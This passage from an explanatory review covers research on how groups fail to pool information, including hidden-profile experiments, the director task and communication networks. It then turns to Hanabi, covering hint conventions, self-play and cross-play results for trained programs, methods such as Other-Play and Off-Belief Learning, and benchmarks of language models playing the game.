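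Payment made people's judgments more alike. When the facts pointed towards B, 90% of members preferred B before the discussion, compared with 61% in the 1985 experiment. But groups working from memory chose the best candidate in only 2 of 18 cases, fewer than expected by chance.

When members could bring their information sheets into the discussion, groups succeeded in all 12 cases. Practice is unlikely to explain the jump to 100%. The same people had already made three decisions without their sheets, but groups in a second experiment made five decisions from memory without steadily improving.

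Forgetting can explain the low score without any bias in what people said. Under the payment formula, a group that shares everything its members remember has a better than even chance only if each member remembers at least 58% of their facts, and members remembered about 33%. At that rate, a typical discussion makes the $6 candidate look worth about $1.05 and the $2 candidate about $2.54.

Lightle and colleagues cut the number of attributes for each candidate from 16 to 7. Members then remembered 84.9% of their facts correctly. If members had shared all the facts they remembered correctly and made no mistakes, groups would have succeeded 78% of the time, but they succeeded in only 14 of 40 cases (35%).

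That is close to the one in three expected from guessing, but 93% of the time the groups chose the candidate with the highest total on a checklist they filled in as they talked. Many of the checklists were wrong because members misremembered 12.7% of their facts, for example writing "positive" where the sheet had said "negative". Groups corrected 124 of the 141 mistakes about facts that everybody had read, but when only one member had read a fact, the others had no way to notice a mistake about it.

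In a hidden profile, the facts that only one person holds are the ones that favour the best option, so correcting mistakes about the facts everyone knows helps the wrong option. Lightle and colleagues estimated that groups would have succeeded about 67% of the time, avoiding nearly half of their failures, if they had been able to correct mistakes about private facts equally often. This difference in what groups can correct may also explain part of the attention they give to facts everyone knows, because those are the facts they can disagree about.

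Members of these groups shared most of what they knew, but they often made honest mistakes when passing it on. "Withheld information" is therefore a poor description of their failure. An observer who only counted the facts mentioned would have concluded that the team communicated well.

People at work can usually consult their notes, and Lightle and colleagues accept that managers can bring whatever information they like to a meeting. But they argue that poor memory in the laboratory stands in for a limited ability to process and express information elsewhere. That is plausible for a committee with hundreds of pages to read, but less so for a team with a short list of facts in front of it.

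### When every fact comes out

The payment formula also specified exactly what each fact was worth. Most facts take more judgement to evaluate. For example, a lecturer who allows no interruptions might seem rude to one person and well organised to another.

Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, studied this kind of judgement in individuals working alone. Each participant read some of the facts about several job candidates and formed a preference, then read the transcript of an invented discussion that included every fact but no decision. Even with all the facts, participants hardly ever picked the best candidate when their first set of facts had favoured another. They rated facts that agreed with their first preference as more convincing than facts that contradicted it.

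In the transcript, whenever a speaker mentioned a fact that the others had also read, the others confirmed it. Psychologists call this *social validation*, and it tends to make a fact seem more accurate and relevant. Another possible explanation, then, is that readers stayed with the wrong candidate because the group had confirmed that candidate's strengths.

In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) set the influence of a first preference against that of confirmation by colleagues. Some participants first read facts that favoured option C, then a transcript in which imaginary colleagues confirmed facts that favoured option B. Confirmation should draw these participants towards B, while a first preference should keep them with C. First preferences still drew participants towards C, even though the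 confirmation favoured B. A second experiment, which also removed the conversation, led to the same conclusion.

Faulmüller and colleagues compared these individuals with real groups and estimated that almost half of groups would fail even if their members shared every relevant fact and coordinated perfectly. By contrast, there were 12 successes out of 12 among people who kept their sheets, but those people had a formula that fixed the value of every fact, so a first impression gave them no reason to discount one. Full disclosure may not be enough for people who must judge the facts for themselves, although it was enough for most of the language-model groups that Li and colleagues forced to disclose everything at the start.

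Repetition can mislead people further. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* proposes that listeners fail to discount an argument they have already heard, and illustrates the problem with three judges and two candidates. Candidate A has six strengths and three weaknesses, while B has three strengths and six weaknesses. All three judges know A's weaknesses and B's strengths, but each of A's strengths and B's weaknesses is known to only one judge. If every judge reads out everything they know, a listener hears six statements in A's favour and nine against, but nine in B's favour and six against. A listener who counts statements instead of distinct facts will therefore prefer B, the weaker candidate, even though the judges have shared all their information.

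Members may also use the discussion to bargain over their favourites without weighing the facts much. In the 1985 experiment, 52 of 56 groups chose a candidate who had the most support at the start or was tied for it. Bargaining would produce this pattern, but so would members mainly mentioning facts that support their favourite, because members with the same favourite have many of the same arguments.

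Disagreement at the start should make an early, wrong consensus less likely. In 1985, however, Stasser and Titus found that groups that began split did no better than the rest. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues later asked 135 groups of three to choose between four job candidates. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one, and groups that began with a disagreement did better. The later study deserves more weight because the 1985 comparison included only 38 groups.

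Whether members share what they know still matters. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on facts everyone knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed facts known to a single member. Discussing common facts did harm only if it left less time for the facts known to one member.

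### Reaching for an object the speaker cannot see

Omar forgot that Ines could not enter the bedroom. Psychologists have studied a closely related lapse, in which a listener fails to consider what a speaker can see. They usually use the *director task*. Two people sit on opposite sides of an upright grid of compartments that hold everyday objects. One of them, the director, tells the other which objects to move. Both know that covers on the director's side hide some of the compartments from the director.

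*Limits on theory of mind use in adults* (Keysar, Lin and Barr, 2003) used a version in which the director was the experimenters' assistant and read from a script. The director might say "move the tape", meaning a cassette tape that both people could see. Only the participant knew that a bag in a covered compartment held a roll of sticky tape. Since the director could not know about the roll, the request could only mean the cassette.

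Participants tried to move the hidden object in 30% of such cases, and 71% did so in at least one of four cases. When an unrelated object such as a battery replaced the roll, nobody reached for it. Keysar and colleagues concluded that adults have a well-developed theory of mind but do not reliably use it to interpret what others do.

In *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use*, Hawkins and Goodman (2016) repeated the experiment online with pairs of ordinary participants and the original wording. They left out the bag, so listeners could see the hidden object. This time 93% of listeners made the mistake at least once, and they made it in 43% of cases. All of them had passed a quiz checking that they knew the director could not see behind the covers. They had literal theory of mind on this point but did not act on it, much as language models can predict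 an opponent's move and then fail to use the prediction.

The scripted instructions may have caused some of the errors. When Hawkins and Goodman let directors choose their own words, errors fell from 43% to 24% of cases. Twenty judges rated the scripted phrases as fitting the hidden object at least as well as the intended one, but rated the directors' own phrases as fitting the intended object much better. Most of the remaining errors involved two pairs of objects that are hard to tell apart in words, such as a round hairbrush and a flat one. Without those two pairs, the error rate was 10%.

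Speakers seem to add detail because they know the listener can see things they can't. Suppose a speaker sees one blue square, and there is a 40% chance that a compartment only the listener can see into holds a square of another colour. If the listener picks at random among the objects that fit the description, "the square" succeeds with probability 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, while "the blue square" always succeeds. If the speaker can see into every compartment, the extra word is unnecessary.

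In *The division of labor in communication*, Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018) proposed a model in which keeping another person's view in mind takes effort, so each partner should do less of it when they expect the other to do more. Their experiments supported the model in two ways. Speakers described objects in more detail when some compartments were covered, without being told to. Listeners made fewer mistakes as the session went on when they were paired with a director whose scripted descriptions were vaguer than they had reason to expect.

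On this account, the listener who reaches for the roll of tape relies on a convention that speakers will be precise when some objects are hidden. The scripted director did not follow that convention. People may therefore ignore a partner's view less often in ordinary conversation than the 2003 figures suggest, though listeners still made errors when directors spoke freely.

In *The director task*, Rubio-Fernández (2016) questions whether the task measures theory of mind at all. A listener can get a perfect score by ignoring the covered compartments, which takes attention but no thought about the director's mind. In one earlier study, adults did about as well when a picture of a camera replaced the director. The task also requires listeners to disregard the fact that, in most conversations, people can know about and refer to things they can't currently see.

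To separate attention from theory of mind, Rubio-Fernández gave 21 pairs of students grids on two computer screens. Each listener saw one object on a grey background and believed the director could not see it. In some later rounds the director could see it, and might ask for "the orange fish" when the listener thought the director saw only one fish. Sixteen of the 21 listeners came to suspect that the director knew about the hidden object. To notice this, they had to keep track of what the director was supposed to know.

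Four listeners noticed nothing odd and reported trying to ignore the grey square. Under the usual scoring, they would count as the best at taking another's perspective, even though they were probably thinking about the director least. A low error rate in the director task is therefore weak evidence of good theory of mind, and a high error rate may reflect poor attention or a misleading script.

Listeners made all these errors. When a partner's constraints are ignored, though, the mistake often starts with the person who makes the request or plan. The evidence about speakers is more encouraging, since they adjusted their words without prompting. But the experimenters had put the covers in plain view. These experiments don't test whether people can do what Omar had to do, which was to recall a rule about the bedroom while he was busy in the kitchen.

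### Who can write to whom

In a face-to-face discussion, everyone hears everything that is said, so a message cannot go to the wrong person. To study how messages are routed, an experimenter has to control the channels. Leavitt did this with a partitioned table in *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance* (1949), a doctoral thesis that became an influential article in 1951. Five students sat around the table, unable to see one another, and passed written notes through slots. Leavitt blocked some of the slots to control who could write to whom.

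Each student had a card with five symbols from a set of six, and exactly one symbol appeared on all five cards. Every member of the group had to learn which one it was. In any network, five people need at least eight messages to do this. Four messages bring the information on the other cards to one person, and four more carry the answer back. For n people, the minimum is 2(n − 1).

Leavitt compared four networks, with five groups in each. In the circle, everyone could write to two neighbours. The chain was a circle with one link missing. In the Y, three people could write to a central member, and the fifth could write only to one of those three. In the wheel, four people could write only to a central member. Every group solved 15 problems.

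| Network | Fewest messages for a correct solution | Fastest correct solution | Errors over 15 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 19.6 | 50.4 seconds | 16.6 |
| Chain | 11.2 | 53.2 seconds | 9.8 |
| Y | 9.8 | 35.4 seconds | 2.6 |
| Wheel | 8.0 | 32.0 seconds | 9.8 |

The figures are averages across groups, either of each group's best attempt or of its total errors. All five wheel groups reached the minimum of eight messages at least once, while no circle group used fewer than 16. Circle members mostly kept sending messages until they received the answer or could work it out themselves.

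In theory, the circle can finish in three rounds of messages if everyone writes at the same time, and no network of five people can finish in fewer. But this takes 14 messages in a precise order, and the members had no way to agree on that order beforehand. The wheel needed hardly any agreement because its outer members could write only to the person in the middle. Most wheel groups settled into sending everything there by the fourth or fifth problem. As in the theory of teams, the best plan a network allows is a poor guide to what its members will do if they have to find the plan themselves.

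Circle members were aware of the problem. When asked how their group could improve, 17 said it should plan or organise, compared with 3 in the wheel. Only one circle member could correctly describe the group's structure afterwards, while 16 wheel members could. Even so, circle members were more satisfied than members of the wheel, where the people on the outside had little to do.

Most of the wheel's errors came from a single group. Its middle member mistook the information in incoming notes for answers and passed it on to everyone as such. The group recovered after a few problems. A central coordinator prevents messages from going astray, but a misunderstanding at the centre reaches the whole team at once.

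Leavitt's results bear only indirectly on misrouted messages. Members could send as many messages as they liked, so a useless note wasted a few seconds but never used up someone's only chance to speak. The symbols had no meaning and each card was equally informative, so members never had to consider which colleague was likely to know something. Leavitt also tested only five groups per network, and warned that the times varied too much to settle which network was fastest.

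### Knowing who knows what

In most teams, people know about different subjects. Psychologists use the term *transactive memory* for the way a group divides up what its members remember, together with each member's knowledge of who remembers what. A member who knows well who remembers what can send a fact to the colleague who needs it or ask the one person who has the answer.

Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995), in *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion*, tested whether a group with a hidden profile does better when its members know who holds which information. Groups of three read a murder mystery and had to name the guilty suspect. Each member's copy left out some of the important clues, but together the three had them all. Some groups were told at the start who had extra information about which suspect. These groups mentioned more of the clues that only one person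 held, and named the right suspect more often, than groups that were not told.

A hypothetical example shows why this could matter so much. Suppose the solution depends on three clues, each held by a different person, and each person mentions their clue with probability 0.3. All three clues come up about 3% of the time (0.3³). If colleagues know whom to ask, and asking raises each probability to 0.8, all three come up about 51% of the time.

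The most useful comparison is with groups in which each member learned privately that they would get more clues about a particular suspect, but not who the experts on the other suspects were. Knowing only their own expertise did not help get the clues into the discussion.

The contrast resembles the muddy children puzzle, where a public announcement works but private messages would not. Stasser and colleagues conclude that members have to recognise one another's responsibilities, but their experiment does not show how many levels of knowledge this takes. With one level, a colleague would know who the expert is and could ask that person. With two, the expert would also realise that the others were relying on them, and might speak without being asked.

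The experimenters announced who the experts were. Colleagues usually learn this by working together, which strangers in a single session cannot do. Leavitt's groups met for about 50 minutes, while Lightle and colleagues allowed five minutes for each discussion and reshuffled the groups between discussions. Hospital ward staff who hand over patients every day have far more opportunity to learn who notices what.

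In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale compared strangers with people who already knew each other on another task about identifying a suspect. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues, but when each member held several unique clues, groups in which two or all three members knew each other did best. The strangers tended to add up their individual views, while people who knew each other pooled their information. Most groups in hidden-profile experiments consist of students who have just met, so their scores probably exaggerate how badly an established team would do with the same facts.

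## Hanabi: what a hint can carry, and how trained programs play

Hanabi is a cooperative card game from 2010 in which players hold their cards facing outwards, so they can see every hand except their own. Players can therefore see which facts their partners lack, but the rules limit what they may say. The groups that Stasser and Titus studied had no such limits and still failed to pool their facts.

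### The rules

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team tries to build a stack in each colour, from 1 up to 5, and scores one point for every card on the stacks, so the highest score is 25. Each player holds five cards in a game with two or three players, and four cards in a larger game.

The team starts with eight hint tokens and three lives. On each turn, a player does one of these things:

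- Give a hint, which uses up a token. The player names a colour or a number and points to every matching card in one partner's hand, as in "your first and third cards are red".
- Discard a card, which recovers a token.
- Play a card. If it is the next one its colour needs, it goes on the stack. Otherwise the team loses the card and a life.

Completing a stack also recovers a token. The game ends when all the stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when everyone has had one more turn after someone draws the last card. Under the published rules, a team that loses all three lives scores zero, though some researchers count the cards it had played by then.

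Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate in *The Hanabi Challenge* that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. That is too few to tell players both the colour and the number of all 25 cards they need to play. A hint that a partner can act on is often better than one that conveys more facts. Early in the game, telling a partner that four of their cards are blue conveys a lot but doesn't tell them which card to play, while telling another partner that one card is a 1 may let them play it at once.

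The whole team gets one score, so nobody gains by withholding information from a partner. A player can still do so, for example by failing to warn a partner who is about to discard the only blue 5, or can waste a hint on something unimportant. Other failures hardly arise. Everyone hears every hint, so no message can reach the wrong person, and everyone can make the same kinds of move, so no one can overlook a partner's physical limits. Players also can't ask questions or explain themselves in ordinary language.

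### Reading more into a hint

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a Hanabi player's partner points out a green card. The player now knows that the card is green, which the paper calls *grounded* information. If the two have a convention of naming a card's colour only when the card is safe to play, the hint also means "play this".

Experienced players go further with a move they call the *finesse*. Suppose Nina, Otto and Petra take turns in that order. The white stack needs a 2, and the red stack is empty. Nina tells Petra that one of her cards is a 2. Petra will probably take it for the white 2 and play it, but Otto can see that it is the red 2, so the team would lose a life. The only sensible explanation for Nina's hint is that Otto holds the red 1, probably as his newest card, and that Nina expects him to play it before Petra's turn. He plays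 it, and Petra can then play her red 2 safely.

Nina has used one token to get two cards played. This works only if Otto thinks, without being prompted, about what Nina expected Petra to believe. If he assumes the hint doesn't concern him, the team loses a life and a useful card through Petra's mistake.

### One hint for four people

In *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display*, Cox and colleagues (2015) showed how one hint can advise four partners at once. They adapted the method from a puzzle in which people can see every hat except their own. In a five-player game, the method assigns a number from 0 to 7 to each partner's best move and to each kind of hint.

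| Number | As advice | As a hint |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | Play card 1, 2, 3 or 4 | Name a number to the 1st, 2nd, 3rd or 4th player after you |
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | Discard card 1, 2, 3 or 4 | Name a colour to the 1st, 2nd, 3rd or 4th player after you |

Fixed rules determine the advice for each hand. If the hand has a playable card, the advice is to play it. If several cards are playable, 5s take priority, followed by the lowest number. If none are playable, the advice is to discard a copy of a card already on a stack or, if there isn't one, the highest card the team can spare.

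Suppose the red stack has reached 2, the blue and yellow stacks have reached 1, and the green and white stacks are empty. Nina is about to use the last token. Her partners, in order of play, are Otto, Petra, Quinn and Rosa.

| Player | Cards 1 to 4 | Advice | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otto | green 4, red 3, blue 5, white 4 | Play card 2 | 1 |
| Petra | yellow 3, blue 4, red 1, green 3 | Discard card 3 | 6 |
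| Quinn | white 1, green 2, yellow 4, blue 3 | Play card 1 | 0 |
| Rosa | red 4, white 3, green 5, yellow 2 | Play card 4 | 3 |

Nina adds the four numbers (1 + 6 + 0 + 3 = 10), divides by 8 and keeps the remainder, 2. To announce a 2, she has to name a number to Quinn, the third player after her. She might say "your third card is a 4". Any other number in Quinn's hand would work too, because the hint's literal content is not part of the code.

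Each partner now subtracts the numbers for the three hands they can see, adding 8 as needed to get a number from 0 to 7.

| Player | Sum of the other three | Nina's 2 minus that sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otto | 6 + 0 + 3 = 9 | −7 | 1: play card 2 |
| Petra | 1 + 0 + 3 = 4 | −2 | 6: discard card 3 |
| Quinn | 1 + 6 + 3 = 10 | −8 | 0: play card 1 |
| Rosa | 1 + 6 + 0 = 7 | −5 | 3: play card 4 |

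Otto plays the red 3. Petra discards the red 1, which the team no longer needs, and recovers a token. Quinn plays the white 1. Rosa's yellow 2 would also be safe to play, but under the strategy, players disregard advice once two cards have been played since the hint, because a partner may already have played an identical card. She uses the recovered token to give the next hint.

Nina chose among only eight signals, yet each of four people learned which of eight moves to make. This worked because each of them already knew three of the four numbers in her sum, and each was missing a different one.

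Like any convention, the code can do harm if one player doesn't know it. Suppose Nina has never heard of it and wants to tell Rosa which of her cards is yellow. But in the code, naming a colour to Rosa means 7. Otto subtracts 9, gets 6 and discards his third card, the only blue 5 in the deck.

Teams using this code averaged 23.00 points across a million simulated games. A more elaborate version, in which the numbers narrow down what a card is, averaged 24.68 and reached 25 in about three quarters of games. As a full-information baseline, Cox and colleagues also simulated players who cheat by looking at their own cards. These players averaged 24.87, so hiding the cards lowered the average by only about 0.2 points with the best code. The cheating players followed simple rules and could probably have done a little better, though no team can always reach 25. If all fifteen 1s are at the bottom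 of the deck, for example, the team has no time to finish the stacks.

The advantage depends on having several partners to inform at once. A later program of this type, WTFWThat, averaged 24.89 points with five players but 19.45 with two. People could learn to use such codes, but Will, who blogs about the game, reports that other players typically frown on them as "too strong" because they reduce the game to mathematics.

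### Programs that practise with themselves

A program can learn conventions without being given them through *reinforcement learning*, in which it plays a very large number of games and gradually changes its behaviour to score more. In *self-play*, it practises with copies of itself, or with partners that learn alongside it, and researchers usually test the team that trained together.

Bard and colleagues proposed Hanabi as a challenge for this kind of learning. Their strongest general-purpose learner, an actor-critic agent called ACHA, averaged 22.73 points in two-player games after 20 billion turns of practice. SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules, averaged 22.99 without any practice. With five players, ACHA averaged 16.80 and SmartBot 20.25.

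Programs designed for hidden information soon did better. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes a program in which every player tracks a *public belief*, the probability of each possible hand given what every player has seen. When a partner acts, the program lowers the probability of the hands with which that partner would have acted differently. It averaged 23.92 points in two-player games.

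Learning such inferences is difficult because a program has to try random moves to discover better ones, and its partner can't tell an experiment from a signal. Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by showing the partner, during training, both the move the player makes and the move it would have made without experimenting. The partner learns to interpret the second move. After training, the experiments stop, so the two moves are the same. This program, SAD, averages about 24.0 points.

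In *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*, Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2020) raised the record from 24.08 to 24.61 by having programs search before each move. The players start with an agreed policy, the *blueprint*. On its turn, a player simulates many continuations of each possible move, using the different hands it might hold and assuming everyone follows the blueprint afterwards. It then picks the move with the best average result.

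This works if only one player does it. If both players search independently, each interprets the other's moves as blueprint moves when they are not. Each then draws wrong conclusions, and the team plays worse even though each decision is better on its own. Lerer and colleagues avoided this by having every player repeat the searching player's calculation exactly, with the same random numbers, for every hand that player might be looking at. There can be nearly ten million such hands, so the players may postpone the calculation until later hints have ruled most of them out.

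### Why the scores collapse with a new partner

A program that scores 24 in self-play may still play badly with other partners. In *cross-play*, researchers pair programs that trained separately. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained twelve versions of SAD, which averaged 23.97 with their own copies and 2.52 with one another.

The programs had developed different conventions. One SAD player named a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner interpreted this as "play your second card". Bard and colleagues found similar clashes among their ACHA players, many of which scored close to zero in mixed pairs. When they paired ACHA with SmartBot, SmartBot crashed because ACHA made moves that SmartBot's rules assumed no player would make.

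These pairs play cards correctly more often than their low scores suggest. Three misunderstandings are enough to lose every life, and under the published rules the team then scores zero. The pairs still play badly together, but lack of skill is not the cause, since each program plays almost perfectly with a partner that knows its code.

Self-play creates this problem because many codes are equally good and nothing in training favours one over another. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and score a point if they choose the same one. Partners who practise together settle on a lever and score 1 every time, while strangers choosing at random match one time in ten. If one lever is worth only 0.9, partners trained by self-play will never choose it, but strangers should, because it is the only lever that stands out. Choosing at random among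 the other nine would score them about 0.11 on average.

### Training that anticipates a stranger

*Other-Play*, the method Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains programs to choose something like the 0.9 lever:

1. The designers list the game's symmetries, the changes of label that make no difference to play. In Hanabi, these are the 120 ways to rename the five colours.
2. Before each training game, the method renames the colours at random for each player separately. What one player sees as red, the other may see as blue.
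3. A code such as "red means play your first card" now fails most of the time, so the program stops using it.
4. Codes based on numbers survive, because a 1 always has to come before a 2 and the numbers therefore keep their names.

Adding Other-Play to SAD raised the cross-play average from 2.52 to 15.32 and barely changed the self-play score. Training SAD to predict which of its cards were playable raised cross-play to 17.65 without Other-Play, and the two together reached 22.07. Much of the improvement can therefore come from training programs to use the information they have about their own cards.

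Renaming the colours doesn't remove every arbitrary code. One program learned to name any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works whatever the colours are called. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues proved in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) that when several incompatible policies are equally good by Other-Play's own standard, the method does not reliably choose the same one each time.

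*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) restricts what a program may infer from a partner's moves. At the first level, the program interprets every past move as if a player had chosen it at random, so a hint that a card is green means only that the card is green. It also assumes that everyone will play well from now on, using the facts they have. A program trained this way still gives useful hints, but it has no reason to invent a code, because its partner would take a coded hint literally.

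The 2021 paper shows the difference in a small game. One player sees whether a hidden animal is a cat or a dog, and the other has to guess. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. The first player can turn on a lamp without losing points, or give up 5 points to lift a barrier so that the partner can see the animal. Partners trained together by self-play use the lamp and score 10. But "on" means dog in about half of these pairs and cat in the other half, so players from different pairs often lose 10. Players trained with Off-Belief Learning always lift the barrier, so they score 5 every time, even with a partner they didn't train with.

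The method can then reintroduce conventions one level at a time. At the second level, the program interprets past moves as if a first-level player had made them. If a partner passes up a move that looks good, for example, the program infers that the partner knows a reason not to make it. The third level builds on the second in the same way. Hu and colleagues proved that each level has only one solution for a given starting policy and settings, so designers who use the same ones should independently produce compatible players.

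The table gives their average scores in two-player games. Clone Bot is a program the researchers trained to imitate people's moves on an online game site.

| Program | With its own copy | With a separately trained version | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

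The first-level program, which interprets every hint literally, scores almost 21 points. Conventions add only about three points with a familiar partner, but using a convention the partner doesn't share can lose the team nearly all its points.

To test how programs play with unfamiliar partners, researchers usually train several programs with the same code and pair them, although truly unfamiliar partners would come from different code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) checked this shortcut in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, using eleven variants of Other-Play in Yokai, another cooperative card game. Programs averaged 4.89 with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from other variants. The shortcut seems fair for that method and that game, but all the partners were still trained with some form of Other-Play, unlike people.

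### Programs and people

Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play program and one with a self-play program. With Other-Play, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all three lives in 45% of games. With the self-play program, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85% of games. Both averages include points from games in which the team ran out of lives. The self-play program did poorly with people even though it had scored 20.99 in cross-play, where it was paired with separately trained versions of itself.

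For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average score of 17 for pairs of people on one Hanabi website. Such figures are rough because, as Bard and colleagues point out, online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach.

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared the programs Other-Play and SmartBot on both their scores with human partners and those partners' opinions of them. Each of 29 adults played three games with each program without knowing which was which. Siu and colleagues expected Other-Play to do better on both measures because its designers had built it for unfamiliar partners. Scores did not differ significantly, but the players clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every measure of opinion, including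 trust and teamwork.

SmartBot uses common human conventions, and most of these players rated themselves as experienced, so they may have recognised what it was doing. Scores also rose between the first set of three games and the second, whichever program came first. Neither program adapted to the people, so the people had apparently adapted to the game or to their partners. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), a larger study with 241 people, found that a team's final score predicted people's preferences less well than other measures, such as how varied the program's moves were and how well it played with other programs.

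Experiments with people are slow, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built bots to stand in for human players. They trained the bots to imitate moves from more than 100,000 human games, then improved them with reinforcement learning while keeping their play close to human play. Through the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (AH2AC2), other researchers can test their own programs with these bots online, but must register their experiments in advance. The challenge also includes a public collection of 3,079 human games.

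*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) used these bots and another that follows written conventions from H-Group, a community of Hanabi players. Language models had two hours to write a Hanabi program and improve it by testing it with a copy of itself. The finished program then played without help from the model. In some runs, the model also received a description of H-Group's basic conventions.

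| Program | With a separately made version | With the AH2AC2 bots | With the H-Group bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with extra randomness in training | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Written by Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Written by Claude Fable 5.1, with the conventions | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program, with the conventions | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

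The program in the top row plays almost perfectly with separately trained versions of itself but very badly with the H-Group bot. Its versions have converged on a way of playing that differs from the one H-Group's members use. Giving Claude Fable 5.1 the conventions raised its program's score with the H-Group bot by more than five points. The program's score with the AH2AC2 bots fell by about one point, which could be chance.

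Even without the description, Fable's program did far better with the H-Group bot than Off-Belief Learning did. The model had probably already learned some of the conventions, since four models that Chirra and colleagues tested on them scored 83% to 89% of the available points. Those four models were worse at applying the conventions, getting only 42% to 75% right on worked examples, such as what a particular hint from a partner means.

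The neural network in the bottom row trained by self-play but was also rewarded for choosing the same moves as GPT-6 Astra's program. It kept the high scores of ordinary self-play and learned conventions that other players use. Paired with the H-Group bot, it averaged 21.97, slightly more than the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself.

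## Hanabi played by large language models

A language model can play Hanabi without any practice games. Before each turn, software gives it a description of the position in words and a list of legal moves, and the model chooses one. Its training data probably included text about the game, but unlike programs trained by self-play, it hasn't developed a private code with its partners.

In *LLM-Coordination*, first released in 2023, Agashe and colleagues had a model reason about what its partner knew and then check its chosen move, to prevent mistakes that could end the game. *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) instead describes training small language models on Hanabi data. Versions of BERT, a 2018 model, averaged about 10 of a possible 25 points, and larger versions did no better.

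In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with 17 models, the newest from 2025. Each team was two to five separate copies of one model. Every model played ten games at each team size, using the same ten shuffled decks, so no model had easier deals than another.

### Three amounts of help

The models played with different amounts of help, in three set-ups named after Sherlock Holmes, his brother Mycroft and Dr Watson.

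| Set-up | What the model receives each turn | What it must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Watson | The position, its partners' cards, the discards, and what hints have directly told each player | Everything else that follows from the hints, and which move to make |
| Sherlock | The same, plus a list of what each card could still be after the hints so far, advice on strategy, and a routine for calculating probabilities | Which move to make |
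| Mycroft | The position, what hints have directly told it about its own cards, and its own notes from its previous turn | What every player knows, how that has changed, and which move to make |

Suppose Otto holds a yellow 2 and a red 5, and Nina points out his red card. In Watson, every player's prompt states that Otto knows his second card is red. In Sherlock, every prompt also states that he knows his first card is not red. In Mycroft, Otto's prompt mentions his red card, but his partners have to record in their own notes that he knows about it.

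The gap between Sherlock and Mycroft therefore shows roughly how much a team loses when its members keep their own records. The gap between Watson and Sherlock is harder to interpret because Sherlock adds the lists, the advice and the routine at once.

### The scores

Some of the models are *reasoning models*, which write out long working before they answer. These generally averaged more than 13 points even in Watson, while most of the others averaged below 10. In Sherlock, the best models averaged about 15 to 18 points, depending on team size. Teams of three copies of Grok-3-mini had the highest average, 18.0.

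Programs that search before each move score above 23 points. From 80,699 games recorded on the website BoardGameGeek, Ramesh and colleagues estimate that experienced human players score about 18 to 23. The best language models scored about the same as the lowest quarter of those games. People choose which games to record there, so the typical human game may be worse than these records suggest.

There seem to be no published scores yet for models released in late 2026 playing turn by turn. But the program that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote for Chirra and colleagues had a higher average score than any of these teams when paired with a separately made version, so the scores from 2025 models probably understate what current models can do.

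A score below 25 can also reflect a lack of skill, not just coordination failure. Some models tried to play a card before the lower numbers in its colour. One played a green 5 on a stack that had only reached 2, predicting a gain of three points, although the prompt explained the order. The test had no full-information baseline, in which the models could see their own cards, so its results can't show how many of the missing points come from hidden information.

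### When extra information helps

Sherlock raised the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3-mini by about 2.7 points on average, but it lowered the score of every model without extended reasoning except Mistral Medium 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, lost 4.1 points. The models without extended reasoning could follow a simple rule such as "always play the safe move", but instructions to calculate probabilities often confused them.

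To see which parts of the prompt mattered, Ramesh and colleagues had five copies of Grok-3-mini play one deck ten times with each version. They began with the prompt from *SPIN-Bench*, an earlier benchmark by Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025). That prompt lists what each card could be. The five copies averaged 14.5 points with the lists, 15.4 without them, and 16.1 with the full Sherlock prompt, which has the lists and a routine for using them.

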